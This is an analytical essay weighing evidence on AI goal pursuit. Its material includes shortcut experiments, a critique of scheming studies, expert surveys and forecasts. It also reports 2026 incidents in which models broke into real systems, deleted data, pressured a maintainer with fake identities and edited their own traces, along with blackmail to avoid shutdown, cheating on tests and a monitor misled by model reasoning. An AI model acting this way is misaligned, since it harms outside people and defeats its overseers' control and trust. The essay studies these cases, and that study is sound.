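*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to remove such prompting. It gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the model can either request an extension or take another team's credits without approval. Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times. A program checked each model's actions.

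The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 attempts each, but their true rates on these tasks could be as high as about 2%.

The comparisons between versions are more informative than the average:

- When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 attempts. When the official procedure was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210.
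- When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it about 8% of the time if it helped with the task and about 0.5% of the time if it did not.
- Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to the overall rate.

Models therefore took the shortcut more often when it was useful, as instrumental reasoning predicts. A model that was only copying dramatic stories about AI should have responded more to the high stakes. In most cases where a model took the shortcut, it had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

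This supports a weak form of Goal Pursuit, in which some models sometimes take forbidden but useful steps towards an assigned task. It provides very little support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the models sought the extra resources only to finish the task. Other researchers have found that some models resist shutdown or protect their goals from change in some set-ups, though ambiguous instructions may explain part of the results.

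### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s, several researchers believed that they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on scheming in AI risks repeating these mistakes. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, made four criticisms:

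- Many claims rest on anecdotes.
- Many studies lack a hypothesis or a proper control condition.
- Researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming.
- They describe the results in terms such as "pretending" or "willing", which the evidence does not justify.

One study told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and when it did, the researchers warned that models might hide their abilities from testers. But we would expect the same result if models simply follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing whether an alarming story affects the result. A model that wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting down might waver just as much between instructions to recommend two different desserts, which nobody would consider dangerous.

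They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they answer several objections they expect from other researchers, including that a single example is enough to show that something dangerous can happen. They reply that without repeated trials nobody can tell a tendency from an accident, just as one bad line call does not show that a tennis player cheats. This seems right for claims about what an AI would want, but a single clear case can still refute the claim that a behaviour never occurs.

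Another objection is that the stakes are too high to wait for rigorous evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a conclusion should not affect how likely we think it is. They are right, but a government can reasonably act on a 5% chance of disaster, so high stakes may justify precautions even though they don't justify a higher probability estimate. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with chimpanzees is imperfect in one respect, because AI systems improve quickly and careful studies may arrive late.

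The critique applies less to some later work. The experiments on graders and on office shortcuts both compare matched conditions and count what models do over many trials, without relying on what the models say about themselves. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise *Emergent Misalignment* for testing carefully when its effect generalises. The critique applies more to InstrumentalEval, because its scenarios can suggest the behaviour being tested and a model has to interpret the answers.

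### From a laboratory result to a superintelligence

External validity is how far a result holds outside the setting in which it was obtained. To get from any of these experiments to a claim about a superintelligence, four things have to be true:

1. The behaviour reflects a real disposition of the model, and not just the wording of a prompt.
2. The disposition also operates in other settings.
3. It will survive changes in how developers train AI.
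4. It will persist, or grow, in systems far more capable than today's.

The best evidence comes from changing a model's beliefs about its grader, which changed what it did, and from making a shortcut useless, which almost eliminated its use. The evidence from preference rankings is weaker, because models' answers shift with the format and did not affect how well the models worked.

The evidence about other settings is mixed. Training on insecure code affected models' answers on unrelated subjects, and models were sensitive to the grader in more than one test of honesty. But 85% of the shortcuts occurred in three of the seven office tasks, and none of the tasks involved live users, months of work or irreversible consequences.

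We have very little evidence about later training methods. Reward-seeking grew during one training run of o3, while instrumental answers declined by the end of training in two Olmo models. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things in different models, but they show that generalising from one training run is risky. Safety training, which the o3 checkpoints did not have, could also change the result. Developers will presumably change their methods in response to findings like these, which makes the findings less reliable as forecasts.

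The only evidence researchers have about the effects of greater capability comes from trends among existing models. As models grew larger, their preferences became more consistent, their dislike of coercive power increased, and their errors on the hardest questions may have become less coherent. Extending any of these trends to a superintelligence assumes that nothing important changes along the way. How often models recognise a test will probably change. In the office tasks, models clearly mentioned the possibility of a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. If a future model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour will be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

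Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives Goal Pursuit a credence of 30% and would raise it to 70% if sure that a laboratory result carried over to superintelligence. They are 80% sure that the result reflects a real disposition, and they give each of the three later steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that the result carries over is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If a result that fails to carry over is uninformative, their new credence should be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 34%. The same discount applies to reassuring results, such as the perfect records of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on the office tasks.

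Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also difficult to test because Tarsney's argument is strongest for an agent that has near-absolute power within reach, and no current model has been in that position. Experimenters can only simulate it, and a system capable of taking such power might well recognize the simulation.

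## Behaviour of models in use

In an experiment, the researcher chooses how to tempt the model, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Behaviour that nobody tried to provoke partly avoids this problem, but there is no control group, and people often notice the behaviour only after something has gone wrong. In the best-documented cases, several developers found in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill.

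### Four break-ins

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four cases in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Each model's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database |
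| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, but stopped after recognising that it belonged to a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task |

Anthropic studied the first three of the four cases in depth and concluded that the models were reckless and biased in their reasoning. They tended to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm, and they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything in any of the four.

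Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared in July and gave a milder explanation, that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying that it had relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, when the model had a task to finish, it explicitly identified such evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

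*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites similar incidents involving models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so the problem is not unique to Anthropic's training.

### Recklessness or a drive for power

A model might break into a computer because it is reckless about its task or because it wants power for its own purposes. The break-in is about equally likely in either case. A reckless model and a power-seeking one should differ more in what they do once access no longer helps with the task, or once someone offers them a way out.

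Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the incidents with small changes. In replays that began just after the research model's original target had gone offline, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if it had a good reason, and it gave up within four steps every time. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 dropped its original plan once a message stated flatly that the system was real, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

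These results favour recklessness over power-seeking as an explanation. If a reckless model would accept a way out 90% of the time and a power-seeking model 30% of the time (both figures are invented), an acceptance triples the odds that the model is reckless rather than power-seeking. The figure for power-seeking models should be above zero because a careful power-seeking model might also accept to avoid suspicion.

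When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder had come three steps earlier. An agent with a settled aim should give an instruction about the same weight three steps later, so this looks more like carrying on with what it was already doing than steadily pursuing a goal.

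Recklessness still fits part of the Omohundro–Bostrom theory. Omohundro's chess robot sought resources only so that it could play chess. Similarly, Mythos 5 looked for money, without being told to, because it needed a phone number to register an account. Like the shortcuts in the office tasks, this behaviour supports only a weak form of Goal Pursuit.

The behaviour also varied with training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In later tests, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, on which 1 is best, while the released model averaged about 4.1. A defender of the theory can accept this, because Omohundro said only that drives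 would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. But a forecast then has to account for how hard developers will try to counteract them.

### A case that involved deception

Anthropic's four cases involved no concealment, but some of Mythos 5's other behaviour did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident in its own security tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

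In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI judged that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident in a simulation, adding information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. But when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

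The model's bad arguments about the maintainer all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues think that a pull towards completing assigned tasks probably caused this bias, but they say the question is difficult to analyse. A model that wanted power for itself might also find it convenient to call its victims simulated. The one-sided arguments are therefore better evidence that the model was biased towards continuing the attack than evidence of what caused the bias.

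Researchers gave eight models 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The improvement could reflect better motives or better recognition of tests.

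### The dispute over "alien drives"

Yudkowsky and Soares think that observed misbehaviour supports their view of what a superintelligence would want. The online supplement to their book includes *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which lists six lines of evidence:

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
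- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic, or flattering, after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They argue that we should expect this if AIs have "alien drives", which mostly coincide with being helpful but sometimes lead to other behaviour. They contrast this view with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice.

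Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare in models, as it is in people.

The two sides are comparing different pairs of theories. Suppose someone gives a third of their credence to each of three: AIs have alien drives, AIs have human-like drives, or AIs are easy to make nice. Suppose also that a case of sycophancy has a probability of 0.8 under each of the first two and 0.2 under the third. (These figures are invented too.)

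| Theory | Credence before | After one case | After two independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 33% | 44% | 48% |
| Human-like drives | 33% | 44% | 48% |
| Easy to make nice | 33% | 11% | 3% |

Such cases are four times as likely under alien drives as under easy niceness, so they give Yudkowsky and Soares's view some support. But they are equally likely under alien and human-like drives, and no number of them can raise the credence in alien drives above 50%.

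Only behaviour that human motives do not readily explain would help separate those two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models' strange responses to unusual inputs, such as prompts designed to get around safeguards. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect an adversary to choose a superintelligence's inputs. That is fair, but a superintelligence would probably meet many situations unlike its training even without an adversary, so odd responses to odd inputs seem more relevant than the six items on the list.

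In tests that Anthropic ran on 16 models from several developers, some models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic now mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the models took the motive from characters in stories people wrote, which makes the blackmail weaker evidence for instrumental convergence.

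Misbehaviour can be rare across all transcripts but common when a model has an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as its four, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity. When Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 the opportunity, it misbehaved more than half the time. UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A superintelligence would have opportunities all the time, so the rate per opportunity is more useful for predicting its behaviour.

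### Friendly behaviour as evidence

Most conversations with AI models are friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight because developers kept training the models until they talked that way. Barnett and colleagues object that we could dismiss anyone's kindness in the same way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

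We have reason to trust a colleague who offers us food because people have shared food countless times and hardly any of them were poisoners. We have no such record for AI systems that developers rewarded for seeming friendly, so their friendly talk, like other good behaviour in training, is weak evidence about their motives.

Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence that AIs have alien drives must count its absence as at least slight evidence against them. Suppose the probability of a serious scandal in a given year is 30% if AIs have alien drives and 10% if they are easy to make nice. A scandal then multiplies the odds of alien drives by 3, while a year without one multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A year without a scandal is weaker evidence than a year with one, but several such years would add up.

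Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point to situations that training did not cover. People use models in such situations every day and give them new tools, yet they rarely catch one plotting. Good conduct that nobody specifically rewarded should be stronger evidence than polite conversation.

### Amodei on the simple theory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between these two in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that the usual argument that AI will seek power rests on an unstated assumption that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. The models Anthropic has studied instead absorb a wide range of human-like motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and later training seems to select among these more than it creates a new goal.

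Amodei still thinks such models could be dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, take a moral idea to a terrible extreme, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. Mythos 5 did something a little like the last when it treated real people as part of an exercise. A model could do any of these things without working out that power is useful for almost any goal.

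Amodei's company can study its models more closely than outsiders can, but it also sells them, so it has an interest in describing their problems as fixable. His observation fits the incidents well, since a single-minded maximiser would not forget an instruction within three steps. But it describes models trained by current methods, and longer training on difficult tasks could make their motives narrower.

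### What observers miss

Known incidents are a skewed sample of what models do, because developers can report only what they find. Anthropic published its first three cases nine days after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models, and urged other developers to search their records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth case. AISI noticed its incident only because security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system.

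The selection of cases can distort the picture in both directions, because dramatic failures are more likely to make the news than uneventful sessions, but a model that covered its tracks well would not appear in the record at all. The absence of concealment in four known cases is therefore weak evidence about cases that nobody has found. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the system flagged about 50%. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' reasoning is becoming harder to read, as they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps.

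Single cases can also mislead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that its incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". One research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

The most serious limit of this evidence is that it comes from systems that could not have taken over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on safety tests of weaker AIs to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) replies that they do not explain why the two conditions should be so sharply divided. Barnett and colleagues likewise expect a long middle stage in which AIs are like Microsoft,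 which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world.

If AI systems do gain power gradually, their behaviour at each stage should help predict their behaviour at the next. It would be a poor guide to a system that hid its aims while it waited for a chance at real power, but the models in the 2026 incidents were not patient. They took conspicuous risks to finish exercises of no lasting value, which a patient system would have had good reason to avoid.

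## Expert estimates and the record of past predictions

Researchers who survey AI experts rarely ask them what a superintelligent AI would want. They usually ask how likely a disaster is, but AI could contribute to a disaster without having harmful goals of its own, for example by helping terrorists design a virus.

Famous experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). LeCun and Hinton shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain the gap between their estimates.

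### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The team believed it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The answers are now three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

In one question that came close to covering AI's goals, respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below "even chance" (40–60%). This counts somewhat against Goal Pursuit, since only a few systems needed to have the trait. But the question covered only systems in 2043, and respondents disagreed widely.

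*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked about AI drives without giving a date by which they would appear. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 of them, mostly academics, took part. About 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals or drives of their own. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

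| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups gave fairly similar answers about drives but differed far more on whether people could cope with a misbehaving AI. A low estimate of catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that an expert rejects instrumental convergence. The averages for safety researchers are rough because only a handful took part.

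Many respondents knew little about the theory behind the question. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, though a figure in the paper's abstract is not quite consistent with this. Those who knew least about such concepts also worried least about AI. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

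Grace and colleagues asked about extinction too, and gave each respondent one of three versions of the question.

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

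AI wiping people out because they lost control of it cannot be more likely than AI wiping people out for any reason, yet the question about losing control had the highest median. The three versions went to different people, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that the finding is robust because every version got similar answers. This is a fair defence of "around 5 or 10%", but it does not show that respondents had good reasons for those numbers.

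Wording changed the answers even more elsewhere in the survey. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116 when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead.

Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners probably did not dominate the sample. However, most respondents had not studied the subject closely.

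### What forecasters expect

Good forecasters might do better than AI researchers, who have no special training in prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk, and the gap barely narrowed during the tournament.

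Both groups may have arrived with their opinions already formed. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's organisers also found that the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one version of the question and one in 15 million with a version that included examples of very unlikely events. Experts are probably less swayed by how a question is asked, but nobody knows how much less.

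The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt with 22 people. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, such as whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

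This suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about how readily the world changes, not about the next few years. People's starting views on that question affect how they interpret almost any evidence about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The institute asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. They considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

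| Scenario | Median expert, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is closer to superintelligence, so its 10% is more relevant here. That figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's figures, because a catastrophe can kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. An AI that seized control without killing many people would not count.

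We also learn little from these answers about what experts think AI would want. The panel thought a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, was much more likely. Experts gave it a 62% chance and superforecasters gave it 70%. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes, and neither requires an AI with harmful goals.

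Even careful organisers can misreport survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one set of answers as probabilities, although the question had asked panellists to predict other panellists' answers. The institute corrected this after readers objected.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A single number for catastrophe hides the reasons behind it. Joe Carlsmith tried to make them visible in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

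1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own situation: 65%.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use it: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build AI that has this flaw but still looks attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in unintended ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
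5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity: 40%.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The overall probability is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

By 2022 Carlsmith had raised this estimate of about 5% to more than 10%.

Premises 3 to 5 depend most on what AIs would want. Multiplying Carlsmith's original probabilities for them (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40) gives about a 10% chance that AI will take over, if people can build such AI and have strong reasons to use it. The implied chance that AI will try to take over must be higher, because premise 5 requires the attempt to succeed.

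Modest changes to the premises make a large difference to the product:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original figures | 5.1% |
| Every premise 10 percentage points lower | 1.6% |
| Every premise 10 points higher (the last one capped at 100%) | 12.7% |
| Premise 3 raised from 40% to 80%, the rest unchanged | 10.3% |

Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" estimates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. Few people can tell whether they believe something at 40% or 50%, but using 50% instead of 40% for all six premises makes the result almost four times as large. Among reviewers of the report who gave their own figures, the totals ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

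Yudkowsky objects that long chains of this kind make almost anything look unlikely, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so Silver should have put Trump's chance at the fifth well above 50%.

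Carlsmith's probabilities already assume that the earlier premises hold, so in principle they allow for this. In practice, people struggle to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened. They are also reluctant to assign 98% to a step, even when it is nearly certain. A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe, and any other routes would add to the total probability.

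Chains can also hide a common cause behind several premises. Suppose it is equally likely that giving AI safe goals is hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a probability of 80%. If it is easy, each has a probability of 10%. (These figures are invented.) Someone who averages each premise separately gets 45% three times:

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.09

But the premises tend to be true or false together, so the right method is to work out each case and then average:

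(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 ≈ 0.26

The first method gives about a third of the correct answer. Dependence can also lower the probability. If AI did enormous damage while seeking power, governments would probably respond, making permanent disempowerment less likely. Some LEAP forecasters gave a similar reason for doubting that an AI catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold.

Carlsmith's method is still useful for finding where two people disagree, though the overall probability it gives by multiplying the premises' probabilities deserves much less trust. If one person gives premise 3 a probability of 5% and the other gives it 90%, they know to discuss that premise.

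### How earlier predictions turned out

Experts' opinions would carry more weight if their earlier predictions had done well. Armstrong and colleagues drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The predictions showed no sign of converging. When dates after 2100 were excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

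These predictions concern dates, and someone can be bad at predicting when a technology will arrive but right about what it will do. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also looked at several famous predictions in detail.

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were inconclusive. That is a respectable score for such specific predictions, but Kurzweil scored himself much higher, at 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, which extended exponential trends in computing, deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

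The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, did much worse. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The group included some of the best computer scientists alive, who had built working machines and broken the problem into sensible parts. The tasks took many decades longer than the organisers expected.

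In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that its early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, partly because computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. He was largely right, and for the right reasons, but he went too far in suggesting that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do.

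Armstrong and colleagues point out that any reasonable reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus. That is a good reason to be less certain about experts, but not to prefer outsiders, because people remember Dreyfus for being right and have forgotten most of the outsiders who were wrong.

### When experts judge well

Psychologists have found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the kind of task. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions, and the table applies most of them to predictions about what a superintelligence would want.

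| Experts judge well when | Experts judge badly when | A superintelligence's goals |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | They get no feedback | No feedback yet |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Close to unique |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Behaviour |
| What they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | AI changes with each generation |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it | They disagree about whether AIs have goals at all |
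| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective analysis | Theorems and experiments help, but applying them takes judgement |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot | Partly possible, as Carlsmith showed |

Feedback probably matters most. A chess player who misjudges a position usually finds out within an hour, but someone who misjudges a superintelligence's goals may find out too late or never. Armstrong and colleagues advise experts to break the problem down and build explicit models to improve their chances of being right.

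Conditions for predicting AI behavior have improved in one respect since 2014. Researchers can now make predictions about how the next model will behave when it finds a shortcut or learns that someone plans to shut it down, and check them within months. This should make them better at judging models like today's. It helps with superintelligence only to the extent that the same causes still shape its behavior.

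### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Armstrong and colleagues distinguished progress that requires only hard work from progress that requires insight, which they considered much harder to predict. Their example of a problem requiring insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Two independent Lean organisations endorsed it the next day.

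In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median probability was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less. Many doubters argued that these problems required conceptual breakthroughs that current AI could not make. Little more than a year later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

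Forecasters with very different views of AI can get the same score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question resolves only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts a solution, and that can't happen until at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics might also have given 2% for 2027, and would get the same good score.

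Closely reading the rules for settling a question is a forecasting skill, but it doesn't help predict what a superintelligence would want, because that question has no such rules. A forecaster's average score may therefore overstate how much of their skill would carry over.

Mayland's 40% depended mostly on how seriously to take Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that OpenAI released a solution to another of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Hassabis was roughly right about the date, though wrong about the company. In this case an insider with a commercial interest in optimism came closer than the sceptics, but at Dartmouth the insiders were badly wrong. Being an insider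 therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a forecaster should be believed.

### Did early theorists expect AI to misunderstand people?

Few old predictions concern AI's values, and those are hard to score. The best-known dispute is about what early theorists predicted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the machine blows up the building, which throws her body clear. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that pursues the goal of making people happy by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

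In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that theorists had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 could already judge fairly well which outcomes people would want, so Barnett thought this part of the problem had turned out easier than the theorists expected, and that they should say so.

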